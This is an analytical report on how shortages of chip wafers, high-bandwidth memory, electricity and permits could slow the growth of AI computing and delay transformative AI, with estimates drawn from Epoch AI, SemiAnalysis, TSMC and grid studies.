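Each year, chipmakers sell about 2.5 times as much computing power as the year before, and AI companies still can't buy as much as they want. Part of this growth has come from using factory capacity that previously made chips for phones and computers, and most of the capacity that can be switched to AI may have been switched by the end of 2027. A slowdown after that could delay transformative AI by leaving developers with less compute for research and training. Even after they had built AI that could do most jobs, there might be too few chips to run it across the economy.

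### From silicon wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimeters across. TSMC uses light to print circuits onto the wafer layer by layer, then cuts it into dozens of processors. Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory from layers of DRAM, the working memory found in ordinary computers. Packaging then joins the processors to the high-bandwidth memory.

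| Part or step | Main makers | Timing | Supply in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced production | From about 16 to 10 weeks before sale | Short, above all for the 3-nanometer process |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Needed about 8 weeks before sale | Short |
| Packaging | TSMC, with some work done by subcontractors | Starts about 8 weeks before sale | Tight but easing |

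Epoch AI's estimates imply that a factory with spare capacity could turn a new order into finished AI chips in about four months. But having to build more factories could delay AI by years.

### Why the shortage moved to processor wafers

Two analyses seem to disagree about how much wafers limit this chain. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. On those figures, wafers should have been the easiest of the three to get more of. But in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) reported that TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers had become one of the tightest limits. They expected AI to take just under 60% of those wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

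The percentages refer to different sets of wafers. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Epoch AI's 12% is a share of all wafers from the 3- to 5-nanometer generations, about 3.3 million in the period it covers, so AI chips used roughly 400,000. Most of those came from the 5-nanometer generation, which includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In 2026 the main AI chip families are all moving to 3 nanometers, including Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3. AMD had already started the move, and Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek were already using that process for phones.

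Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply the world made only about 1.2 million 3-nanometer wafers in the same period. If all 400,000 AI wafers had been 3-nanometer, AI's share would have been about a third instead of 12%. Most of the remaining rise to 60% comes from growth in the number of AI chips. SemiAnalysis, unlike Epoch AI, also counts the ordinary processors and networking chips that AI systems need.

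Packaging became less scarce over the same period. By the end of 2025 TSMC could package 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month, more than four times as many as two years earlier, and analysts expected about 100,000 by the end of 2026. TSMC has little reason to expand much further while it lacks processors to package. But the easing has been uneven. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports that a lack of packaging led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

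The shortage of 3-nanometer wafers doesn't strictly limit the number of AI chips, because companies can keep making older models. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more of its older Blackwell chips than its newer Rubins in 2026. A memory shortage is harder to avoid, because both old and new AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and new ones need more of it. Rubin has 50% more than the first Blackwells, and its successor, Rubin Ultra, will have about four times as much as Rubin. If memory output doubled while each chip needed 50% more, chipmakers could build only a third more chips.

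### Whether the manufacturers agree

SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to investors and may benefit from predicting a dramatic shortage, so its claims need checking. Its figures for the recent past hold up well. It put TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2025 at about 1.19 million wafers, and Epoch AI estimated 1.28 million from TSMC's published revenue.

TSMC's outlook has become more pessimistic since SemiAnalysis wrote. In April 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October 15 he would no longer give a date. According to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026), Wei told analysts that the gap was still large and that TSMC couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders.

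ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, gave a similar account the same week. It had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that these increases will not fully meet demand and that ASML is looking for ways to expand further. Some customers already want to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*).

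Memory makers were at least as pessimistic in the spring. CNAS quotes Micron's chief executive as expecting supply to stay "substantially short of the demand for the foreseeable future". The head of SK Hynix thought the shortage could last until 2030.

All these companies can charge more when customers fear a shortage, so their spending is better evidence than their statements. TSMC plans to invest a record $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. None of the companies confirms SemiAnalysis's exact shares of 60% and 86%. TSMC reports only that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips and many other processors, made up 68% of its third-quarter revenue and smartphones 21%.

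Output can keep growing during a shortage. TSMC's revenue was $46.7 billion in that quarter, and 3-nanometer chips made up 33% of its wafer revenue. If wafers brought in about 85% of total revenue, as they did in late 2025, TSMC sold about $13 billion of 3-nanometer wafers, twice as much as a year earlier. Some of that increase probably came from higher prices, but TSMC must also have produced many more wafers. It has been running its machines beyond their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, which it can't do indefinitely.

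### Why factories take years to add

TSMC and the memory makers need more cleanrooms before they can install more machines. A cleanroom is a factory hall kept almost free of dust because a single speck can ruin a chip. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer.

TSMC's next 3-nanometer plants will come too late to change much in 2027. 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that TSMC's second Arizona factory will start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and that another in Tainan, Taiwan, will start in the first half of 2028. Wafers started in Arizona in September 2027 would become finished AI chips in about January 2028, and a new factory takes time to reach full output. TSMC plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six elsewhere. This concentration in Taiwan creates a separate risk that a conflict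 there could disrupt the supply.

The current shortage goes back to 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the big memory companies invested less than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. They were cautious because of what had happened in the pandemic. Customers had ordered the same chips from several suppliers to be sure of getting enough, and chipmakers lost a great deal of money expanding to meet these inflated orders. Memory makers had even more reason for caution, because earlier cycles of boom and bust had reduced the number of significant producers from more than 20 in the 1990s to today's three.

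TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether demand for AI is real. TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more. It would have to pay for any factories left empty, whereas a shortage mostly hurts its customers. TSMC made record profits during the shortage, with a gross margin of 66%. Competition is probably the best reason to expect it to invest more boldly. Samsung has won orders from Tesla, and Elon Musk's companies have started a chipmaking project called TeraFab, though TSMC is negotiating to run TeraFab's factories.

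Expected power shortages can also limit investment in chip factories. A company that doubts it will have electricity for a million chips won't order them, so the chipmaker sees less demand than there really is and builds less factory capacity. If the power then arrives sooner than expected, there won't be enough chips to use it.

### What AI companies gain by outbidding phone makers

Until new factories open, AI companies can get more wafers mainly by taking them from other buyers. Smartphone makers were due to receive 437,000 3-nanometer wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues calculated that shifting 5% of them, about 22,000 wafers, to AI would allow roughly 100,000 more Rubin chips or 300,000 more of Google's TPUv7s. Shifting 25% would allow 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUs.

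These numbers are small next to total production. A TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s, so 1.5 million of them would add about 3.5 million H100-equivalents. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, chipmakers will sell about 32 million H100-equivalents, so the 25% shift would add about a tenth. Even if AI companies took every smartphone wafer, they would gain about 14 million H100-equivalents, or less than five months of growth at the current rate. Rubin, a newer design, might get more computing power from each wafer, but even twice as much would equal only about eight months of growth.

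The extra processors would need high-bandwidth memory too. It takes up three to four times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same storage, so factories that switched from making DRAM for consumer devices would produce much less memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that a 25% fall in sales of phones, PCs and other consumer devices would free DRAM equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory. The same factories could use that capacity to make only 20% to 27% more high-bandwidth memory. Chiam and colleagues expected sales to fall by 10% to 15%, which would allow 8% to 16% more. Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it now earns memory makers about as much as high-bandwidth memory, so they may not want to switch even that much production unless AI companies pay them more.

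### How long sales can keep growing

In October 2026 Epoch AI found signs that the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power sold was slowing further, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The latest figures also included no sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so any slowdown could be a pause between chip generations.

A rough calculation suggests that growth in AI computing power might start to slow in 2028. Raising AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers from 60% to 86% in 2027 would give it 1.43 times as many, even if TSMC made no more in total. If total output also rises 1.3-fold, in line with ASML's planned expansion, and designers get 1.4 times as much computing power from each wafer, the AI computing power sold would grow 2.6-fold that year (1.43 × 1.3 × 1.4). In 2028 AI's share could rise only from 86% to 100%, so with the other two factors unchanged, growth would be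 limited to about 2.1-fold, and after that to 1.8-fold a year. AI chips could delay the slowdown by also taking capacity on the older 5-nanometer and newer 2-nanometer processes, but CNAS reports that customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028.

Improvements in chip design may also slow. Part of the past gain came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers, which now take up 8 or 4 bits each instead of 32. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so going from 32 bits to 4 makes it about eight times as fast. Epoch AI sees little or no room to reduce precision further. If the 1.6-fold yearly growth in chip performance since 2015 includes the whole eightfold gain, other improvements contributed only about 1.3-fold a year, the rate Todd assumes for future chips.

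Growth in the total stock of chips would slow later than growth in sales. The table compares sales that keep growing 2.5-fold with sales whose growth drops suddenly to 1.56-fold in 2027, the rate Todd expects later in the decade.

| Year | Sales growing 2.5-fold: sold that year | Total at year's end | Sales growing 1.56-fold from 2027: sold that year | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 million | 52 million | 32 million | 52 million |
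| 2027 | 81 million | 134 million | 51 million | 103 million |
| 2028 | 203 million | 337 million | 79 million | 182 million |
| 2029 | 508 million | 845 million | 123 million | 306 million |
| 2030 | 1,270 million | 2,110 million | 192 million | 498 million |

*H100-equivalents, starting from about 20 million in total at the end of 2025, 13 million of them sold that year.*

Even with the sudden drop, the total would almost double in 2027, but by 2030 it would be less than a quarter of what it would have been otherwise. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, which makes little difference while sales grow fast. If chips lasted four years, those worn out by the end of 2030 would make up about 2% of the total in the fast case but over 10% in the slow one.

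### Whether there are enough chips to run AI

The amount of hardware needed to run an AI model depends on how much the model has to read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's Blackwell systems could have produced at the end of 2025 by running Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model. These systems held 3.4 million chips and provided about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

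A model first reads a request, processing all its tokens at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. Reading is limited mainly by how fast the chips calculate. Writing is limited mainly by memory, because for every new token the chips have to fetch the model's parameters, 500 gigabytes in this case. They can fetch them once for many users at the same time, so serving users together is far more efficient. Epoch AI derived this formula for a rack of 72 chips serving B users, each with a request of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000:

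time in milliseconds ≈ the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first term is the time for calculation and the second the time for moving data. With 100 users, moving data takes longer, which limits the rack to about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, the two times are equal, and the rack generates about 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that, adding users makes each of them wait longer without raising the total. Real systems are slower. After allowing for known software tricks and fitting the formula to 111 measured runs, Epoch AI estimated about 400,000 tokens per second for each rack of the earlier Blackwell model.

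| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens all Blackwell systems could write per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Long requests are typical of AI agents, which reread files and their own earlier work. An agent processing a lot of text can therefore need 40 times as much hardware per word as a chatbot.

Epoch AI compared this supply with several rough indicators of demand. If all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. Token processing, both at Google and across all providers, has grown about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected supply to grow 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9-fold each year. For requests of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake supply within about five months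 on the high estimate and three years on the low one. For the longest requests, the high estimate was already eight times the supply.

Supply has since grown faster than Epoch AI expected in May. The figure of 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity to run AI agents comes from a November index. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the index covers memory and the connections between chips as well as raw speed. That growth is still less than half the tenfold growth in demand. But demand is counted in tokens, regardless of the size of the model that produced them, and part of its growth probably came from small, cheap models. Small models also keep catching up with last year's large ones. Everyday users may therefore notice little, while companies that need the best models for long tasks may pay more. Anthropic has already tightened its usage limits at peak hours.

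### How many AI workers the chips could support

The same study can be used to estimate how many full-time AI workers the world's chips could run:

AI workers = tokens per second × 86,400 seconds in a day ÷ tokens per worker per day

Blackwell systems could generate 6 billion tokens per second at 25,000 tokens per request. Including the rest of the world's AI chips raises this 2.5-fold, if they generate as many tokens per unit of computing power. This estimate assumes that half of the compute goes to research and training, as at OpenAI in 2025. It also adjusts for leading models costing more to run than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's guesses about prices and profit margins imply that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, costs about four times as much. That leaves about 1.9 billion tokens per second, or 162 trillion a day.

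The number of tokens an AI worker would need is harder to estimate. Meta's employees each used around a million output tokens a day, about as many as one copy of a model generates in eight hours at 35 tokens per second. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 5 million tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An AI that did a whole job alone would probably need more tokens than an AI that helps a person do it.

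| Output tokens per worker per day | AI workers, reading 25,000 tokens at a time | AI workers, reading 128,000 tokens at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 162 million | 14 million |
| 5 million | 32 million | 2.7 million |
| 25 million | 6.5 million | 0.5 million |

*Based on the chips sold by the end of 2025, used evenly around the clock.*

If all these numbers grew 4.6-fold by the end of 2026, the middle row would give about 150 million or 12 million workers, both far more than the number of AI researchers in the world. A shortage of inference chips is therefore unlikely to stop AI from automating AI research, though experiments would compete for the same chips.

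Transforming the whole economy would take many more. If it required a billion AI workers, each using 5 million tokens a day, the stock of chips would have to grow nearly sevenfold after 2026 for the shorter requests and about 80-fold for the longer ones. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would have enough chips around the start of 2029 for the shorter requests and in late 2031 for the longer ones. If growth slowed to 1.56-fold a year from 2027, those dates would slip to spring 2030 and summer 2035, a delay of a little over one year for the shorter requests and about four years for the longer ones. Models that needed fewer tokens, or chips better suited to inference, would bring all four dates forward and shorten both delays.

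AI would start to change the economy before there were enough chips to run a billion AI workers. Scarce chips would go first to the work that pays most. At $300 a day, an AI worker costs about $75,000 for a 250-day working year, which is cheap for a senior engineer's job but more than most of the world's office workers earn. If a shortage doubled that price, AI would still spread through software, finance and research, but it would take longer to reach lower-paid work.

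## Whether data centers can get enough electricity

The US grid can't add power as fast as AI companies want it, so many data centers open months or years late. AI computing has kept growing anyway, partly because developers can afford to build their own power plants. A power shortage alone could plausibly delay transformative AI by about six to eighteen months if it would otherwise arrive around 2030, or by up to several years if it would otherwise arrive in the mid-2030s.

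### Where the waiting time goes

A one-gigawatt data center uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces, day and night. To get that much from the grid, a developer applies to the local utility, whose engineers run simulations to check whether the new load would overload power lines or destabilize the network. Utilities can't skip this step, because supply and demand on a grid have to match almost exactly every second, and a mismatch can black out millions of people. If the engineers find a problem, the developer then has to wait for new lines, circuit breakers or power transformers.

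Developers lengthen the queue for grid connections by applying in several places at once and building only where they get the best offer. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimates that US utilities and grid operators had received about a terawatt of requests, not far below the capacity of all US power plants. One utility, AEP Ohio, had 35 gigawatts of requests in mid-2024, and 68% of them came from developers who didn't control any land for the project. S&P Global estimates that the wait is six years or more in key markets.

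New power plants take longer too, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, found:

| Item | Usual time in the past | Time in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of a gas turbine | about 18 months | 3 to 4 years |
| Delivery of a power plant's main transformer | about 18 months | 3 to 4 years |
| Whole gas plant | about 2 years | 4 to 6 years |

Shortages of the same equipment also delay data centers that a utility has already promised to supply. A utility may agree to provide 500 megawatts in 2027 and later say it can't deliver them until 2029, often without paying a penalty. An OpenAI manager told The Information that electrical transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

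Turbine makers have been cautious for much the same reason as chipmakers. General Electric shipped more than 60 gigawatts of gas turbines in 2001, just before demand collapsed, and its output fell below 10 gigawatts a year during a second slump between 2017 and 2022. Its successor, GE Vernova, plans to make 24 gigawatts a year without enlarging its factories. More factory space might not help much, because only four Western companies make the turbine blades, which require rare metals and extremely precise machining.

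Construction of long-distance power lines has slowed as well. The United States added 888 miles of high-voltage lines in 2024, compared with more than 1,700 miles a year in the early 2010s, according to *AI Data Centers, Desperate for Electricity, Are Building Their Own Power Plants* (2025).

### How planners count spare capacity

Grid planners work out how much new demand they can accept from a simple sum:

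headroom = accredited capacity − peak demand − required reserves

The reserves cover breakdowns and extreme weather. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, wants shortages to force power cuts no more than about once in ten years. To meet that standard, it currently needs plants whose combined rated output is about 20% above peak demand.

PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. In the auction for 2027/28, it secured 134,478 megawatts of accredited capacity, which was 6,517 megawatts (about 5%) less than it needed and left a reserve margin of 14.4%. The shortfall makes the risk of blackouts in 2027 higher than PJM's standard allows, though they may not happen. The requirement is based on a forecast of demand, so the shortfall would shrink if some of the expected data centers opened late.

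Solar farms can do little to fill such a gap. They all generate power during roughly the same hours, so each new one does less than the last to help in the evening, when supply is tight. If planners credited new solar with 10% of its rated output, for example, PJM would need 65 gigawatts of it to cover a 6.5-gigawatt shortfall.

Batteries lose value in a similar way. A battery that lasts four hours protects the grid against four-hour shortages, but once a region has enough of them, the remaining risk comes from longer shortages, which another four-hour battery can't cover. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected the United States to add more than 20 gigawatts each of solar and batteries a year, and less than 10 gigawatts of gas in each of 2026 and 2027. After accreditation, they counted only about 15 gigawatts of new capacity a year, rising to a little over 20 by 2030.

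### Predictions of a hard limit

In the same forecast, US data centers add 21 gigawatts in 2026 and 84 gigawatts a year by 2030. Other users also need some of the new supply. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concluded that the country's headroom would turn negative by 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026) similarly reports a forecast that almost all US grids will lack critical spare capacity by 2030.

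When headroom is negative, a utility can still connect a data center and accept a higher risk of shortages, and some developers find local spare capacity that the utility had overlooked. But utilities have good reason to refuse a customer that uses as much electricity as a city if they might have to cut off everyone else to serve it.

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) counted about 140 large data center projects worldwide that were due to open that year, with a total capacity of at least 16 gigawatts. It found that 30% to 50% of that capacity was unlikely to open before the year ended. Only 5 gigawatts were under construction, according to Latitude Media (2026), and a quarter of the projects hadn't disclosed how they would get power. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that a data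 center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

### What electricity costs compared with chips

Epoch AI took the opposite view in a December 2025 article by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. One reason to believe this is that electricity is as cheap for a whole data center, compared with the chips, as it is for a single H100. At $100 per megawatt-hour, a fairly high price for a large user, one gigawatt for a year costs:

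1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × $100 = $876 million

OpenAI's planned training system in Abilene needs roughly a gigawatt of power and would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. A year's electricity would cost only 3% or 4% as much. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent computing that uses 300 megawatts at xAI's Colossus site. Wood Mackenzie estimates that power makes up at most about 5% of that price, even though it comes from relatively expensive gas turbines.

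Waiting is far more expensive. Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI cloud earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening six months earlier is worth $5 billion to $6 billion. That would pay for an entire on-site gas plant, which *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Holbrook and colleagues also argue that a gigawatt serving paying customers can now bring in as much as $100 billion a year, with gross margins above 90%. Such margins can't be typical, since Anthropic recently spent 58% of its revenue on computing. But the older, lower estimate of revenue is enough to show that waiting costs more than building the plant.

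### Engines, turbines and fuel cells

High profits don't help if nobody can deliver the equipment, and the largest turbines are the hardest to get. Data centers can use smaller machines, which more companies make. Pandey and colleagues compared them in December 2025:

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for equipment | Installation | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines derived from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks | Booked-up factories, less efficient at partial load |
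| Industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Fairly quick | Less efficient, slower to start |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Up to 10 months for larger engines | Hundreds of machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Not given | Weeks | High cost, parts that last only 5 or 6 years |

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but little of the other pollution that makes permits for turbines hard to get. The longest waits in the table are no longer than the usual wait for a grid connection, and renting truck-mounted equipment can cut them to months. But turbines have since become scarcer. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that the first open delivery slots were after 2030. One buyer paid a total of 46% more than the factory price to take over someone else's earlier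 slot. Orders for data centers have therefore shifted to piston engines, which utilities seldom want.

A plant that serves a single data center also needs spare machines. To supply 200 megawatts reliably, a developer might install 26 engines of 11 megawatts each (286 megawatts in total) and run 23 of them at about 80% of capacity. Developers can save money by accepting more interruptions. The US grid supplies power about 99.93% of the time, which leaves about six hours a year without it. Meta aims for only 99% at many of its AI data centers, which allows up to 88 hours of downtime a year.

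AI training strains a small power system because thousands of chips start and stop computing at the same time. At the first Colossus site, demand swung by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft. xAI installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the swings. On a public grid, the combined momentum of many large generators would absorb much of the fluctuation.

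Fuel can also arrive late. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico was due to get a gas pipeline in August 2026, but regulators had not approved a route by then. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. The developer had also replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells after trouble with its air permits. The 2.45-gigawatt fuel cell plant would be far larger than any in operation.

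Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site power at AI data centers, about 20 of them placed in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But they expect on-site plants to power only about 3 gigawatts of US computing equipment by the end of 2026. Reaching 40 gigawatts by the end of 2028, roughly the scale SemiAnalysis has suggested, would require that figure to almost quadruple in 2027 and again in 2028.

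Other analysts expect less from on-site power plants than SemiAnalysis, which expects them to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Goldman Sachs thought they could meet a quarter to a third of the growth in data center electricity demand through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). The analysis described in Krawczyk's *Data center demand is soaring, and off-grid gas won't fix the problem* found that on-site gas probably won't prevent a large shortfall.

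### Solar power, flexible demand and distant sites

Solar panels and batteries avoid the waits for turbines, pipelines and most air permits. In Sparks, Nevada, the companies Crusoe and Redwood Materials have run a small data center since June 2025 on 12 megawatts of solar and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported that it was available 99.2% of the time over seven months.

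If the panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, they can support a steady load of 3 megawatts, and the batteries can carry that load for 21 hours. A one-gigawatt version would need about 4 gigawatts of solar panels and 21 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The panels would equal about a fifth of the solar capacity the United States adds in a year and would take up a lot of land. Without a grid connection, the site would need gas backup or many more batteries for long cloudy periods.

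Flexible demand may be the cheapest solution. Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, so if a data center agrees to use less power when supply is tightest, a utility can connect it without waiting for new power plants. The operator can pause training, move work to another region, or switch to batteries and backup generators. Shutting down completely for 100 hours a year would reduce a data center's output by about 1%, much less than it would lose by opening two years late.

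Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think flexible demand could easily free up tens of gigawatts, but they don't expect wide use soon because regulations and contracts change slowly. Texas has gone further than most places. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, a 1,000-megawatt data center can connect where the power lines could supply only 100 megawatts, if it never draws more than that from the grid and generates the rest itself. This doesn't speed up the connection, but it lets more of the site start running before new lines are built. A data center without its own power plant can also connect if it lets the grid operator cut its power use when lines are full. ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) argues that prices should reward such flexibility, since many AI workloads can move to another time or place. Inference is less flexible than training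 because customers are usually waiting for an answer.

Spreading a training run over several sites lets a developer use smaller amounts of spare power in different regions. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined a 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before resorting to this. Distributed training can allow a larger single run, but it doesn't increase the total power available for AI.

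### What companies have built

Epoch AI's satellite-based tracking of the largest data centers shows that the record for power capacity at a single site has grown about 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year over roughly the same period, because energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year. So the best-funded developers have not had to slow down for lack of power, though growth at the largest sites is little evidence about companies still waiting for electricity.

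The total power needed for AI has roughly doubled each year, but this is weaker evidence because Epoch AI calculates it from chip sales, and some of those chips may be in storage without power. Companies probably wouldn't keep competing for chips if they couldn't power most of them, but outsiders would find it hard to detect a backlog of unused chips lasting several months.

Sightline Climate's forecast of total capacity looks too pessimistic. If AI's power needs doubled again in 2026, that year's new chips would need about 30 gigawatts, almost twice the capacity of all the projects on Sightline's list. Some chips go into smaller or older data centers that the list leaves out, but Sightline must also have missed large projects. SemiAnalysis argues that the claim that half of projects are late relies on a total that is off by a factor of two or more. But SemiAnalysis has also reported long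 delays, including at an Oracle site that has slipped to 2029 because it lacks a gas pipeline.

Data centers often open late. In the past, only about 72% of those due within a year opened on time, according to Goldman Sachs figures cited by the American Public Power Association. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) projects that the on-time share will fall to 50% to 60% of capacity over the next year or two, but still forecasts that US data center power demand will rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 gigawatts in 2027.

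Some data center projects are late for reasons other than power. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, also reports shortages of skilled workers, and Holbrook and colleagues put the gap at 288,000 workers in 2027. Local and state opposition is growing too. Walton (2026), in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*, reports that a pause on data centers in Texas in August 2026 put 20% of planned US capacity at risk of delay. A long pause would be especially damaging because developers plan to build more on-site power in Texas than in any other state.

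### China, Europe and the Gulf

China has much less trouble supplying electricity than the United States. After touring China's AI centers in 2025, the technology analyst Rui Ma reported that people there considered energy a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). China connected 429 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. Most of it was wind and solar, but it also included 54 gigawatts of coal and gas, more than five times the gas capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add in 2026. For now, this spare power does little to speed up AI because Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. If they get enough chips, a power shortage in the United States would have less effect on when transformative AI arrives, but it would have more effect on which country builds it first.

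Europe's grids are crowded too, and Amsterdam and Dublin restricted new data centers before the current boom. The Gulf states have plenty of gas, sunshine and money, and American companies could put some of their chips there. But in April 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing.

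### How long a delay power alone could cause

Late projects delay AI less than one might expect from the headlines. Suppose planned power for AI doubles every year and half of each year's new capacity opens a year late. The capacity in operation is then always 75% of the planned amount, which puts it five months behind the plan. If 28% of new capacity used to open a year late, an increase to 50% adds only two or three months to the delay.

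The delay would be longer only if the power available for AI grew more slowly. The table shows what would happen if the world could add only a fixed amount of power for AI each year after 2026. It starts from 60 gigawatts and assumes that computing per watt improves 40% a year. The delay is how far AI computing would fall behind its recent growth of 2.6-fold a year.

| Power added each year | Total at the end of 2030 | Growth in computing, 2026–2030 | Delay by the end of 2030 | Delay by the end of 2035 |
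|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 160 GW | 10-fold | 1.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 50 GW | 260 GW | 17-fold | 1.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 100 GW | 460 GW | 29-fold | 0.5 years | 2.9 years |

AI probably needed about 30 gigawatts of new power in 2026, so in the top row construction slows slightly and never recovers. The bottom row is close to what SemiAnalysis expects in the United States alone by 2030. The middle row is a reasonable pessimistic case, in which companies raise construction by about two thirds but can't go further, despite strong demand and several years to build new turbine factories and power lines. The delays would be somewhat longer if operators kept running old, inefficient chips instead of replacing them.

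The figures for 2035 probably overstate the effect of a power shortage. Keeping to the recent trend until then would require about 5,400 times as much computing as in 2026, and chip factories are very unlikely to make enough chips for that. If growth in chip sales drops to 1.56-fold a year from 2027, the world's AI computing capacity will grow only about tenfold by 2030. Adding 25 gigawatts a year would be enough to run that capacity, so a power shortage would add little to the delay from the chip shortage.

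## Permits, moratoria and local opposition to data centers

A developer with enough chips, money and generators for a data center still needs permission to build it. In 2026, US cities, counties and states began to pause these permits in large numbers. The pauses have delayed little construction so far, because most are short and many cover places where nobody was about to build. Year-long pauses in the states with the most planned capacity could delay the growth of AI computing by several months. A delay of years would require many states and other countries to keep refusing permits.

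### The approvals a project needs

No single office in the United States approves data centers. A large project may need most of these:

| Approval | Who decides | When a project needs it | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special-use permit | City or county | The land's zoning doesn't already allow data centers | A few months to over a year |
| Air permit | State or local air agency | It has gas turbines, engines or diesel backup generators | Weeks or months for small plants, a year or more for large ones |
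| Construction stormwater permit | Usually the state | Builders will clear and grade a large site | Days or weeks |
| Water permit | State or regional agency | It draws from a river or well, or discharges wastewater | Months to over a year |
| Federal environmental review | Federal agency | It uses federal land or money, or needs a federal permit | One to two years under legal deadlines |
| Utility commission approval | State commission | The utility needs a special contract, power plant or power line to serve it | Several months to two years |

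*Times are approximate and vary widely between states.*

A developer can apply for most of these at once, so the slowest usually sets the schedule. Where the zoning already allows data centers, a developer can build "by right", without a public vote by elected officials. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that Prince William County, in the crowded data center market of northern Virginia, moved to end by-right development in September 2026.

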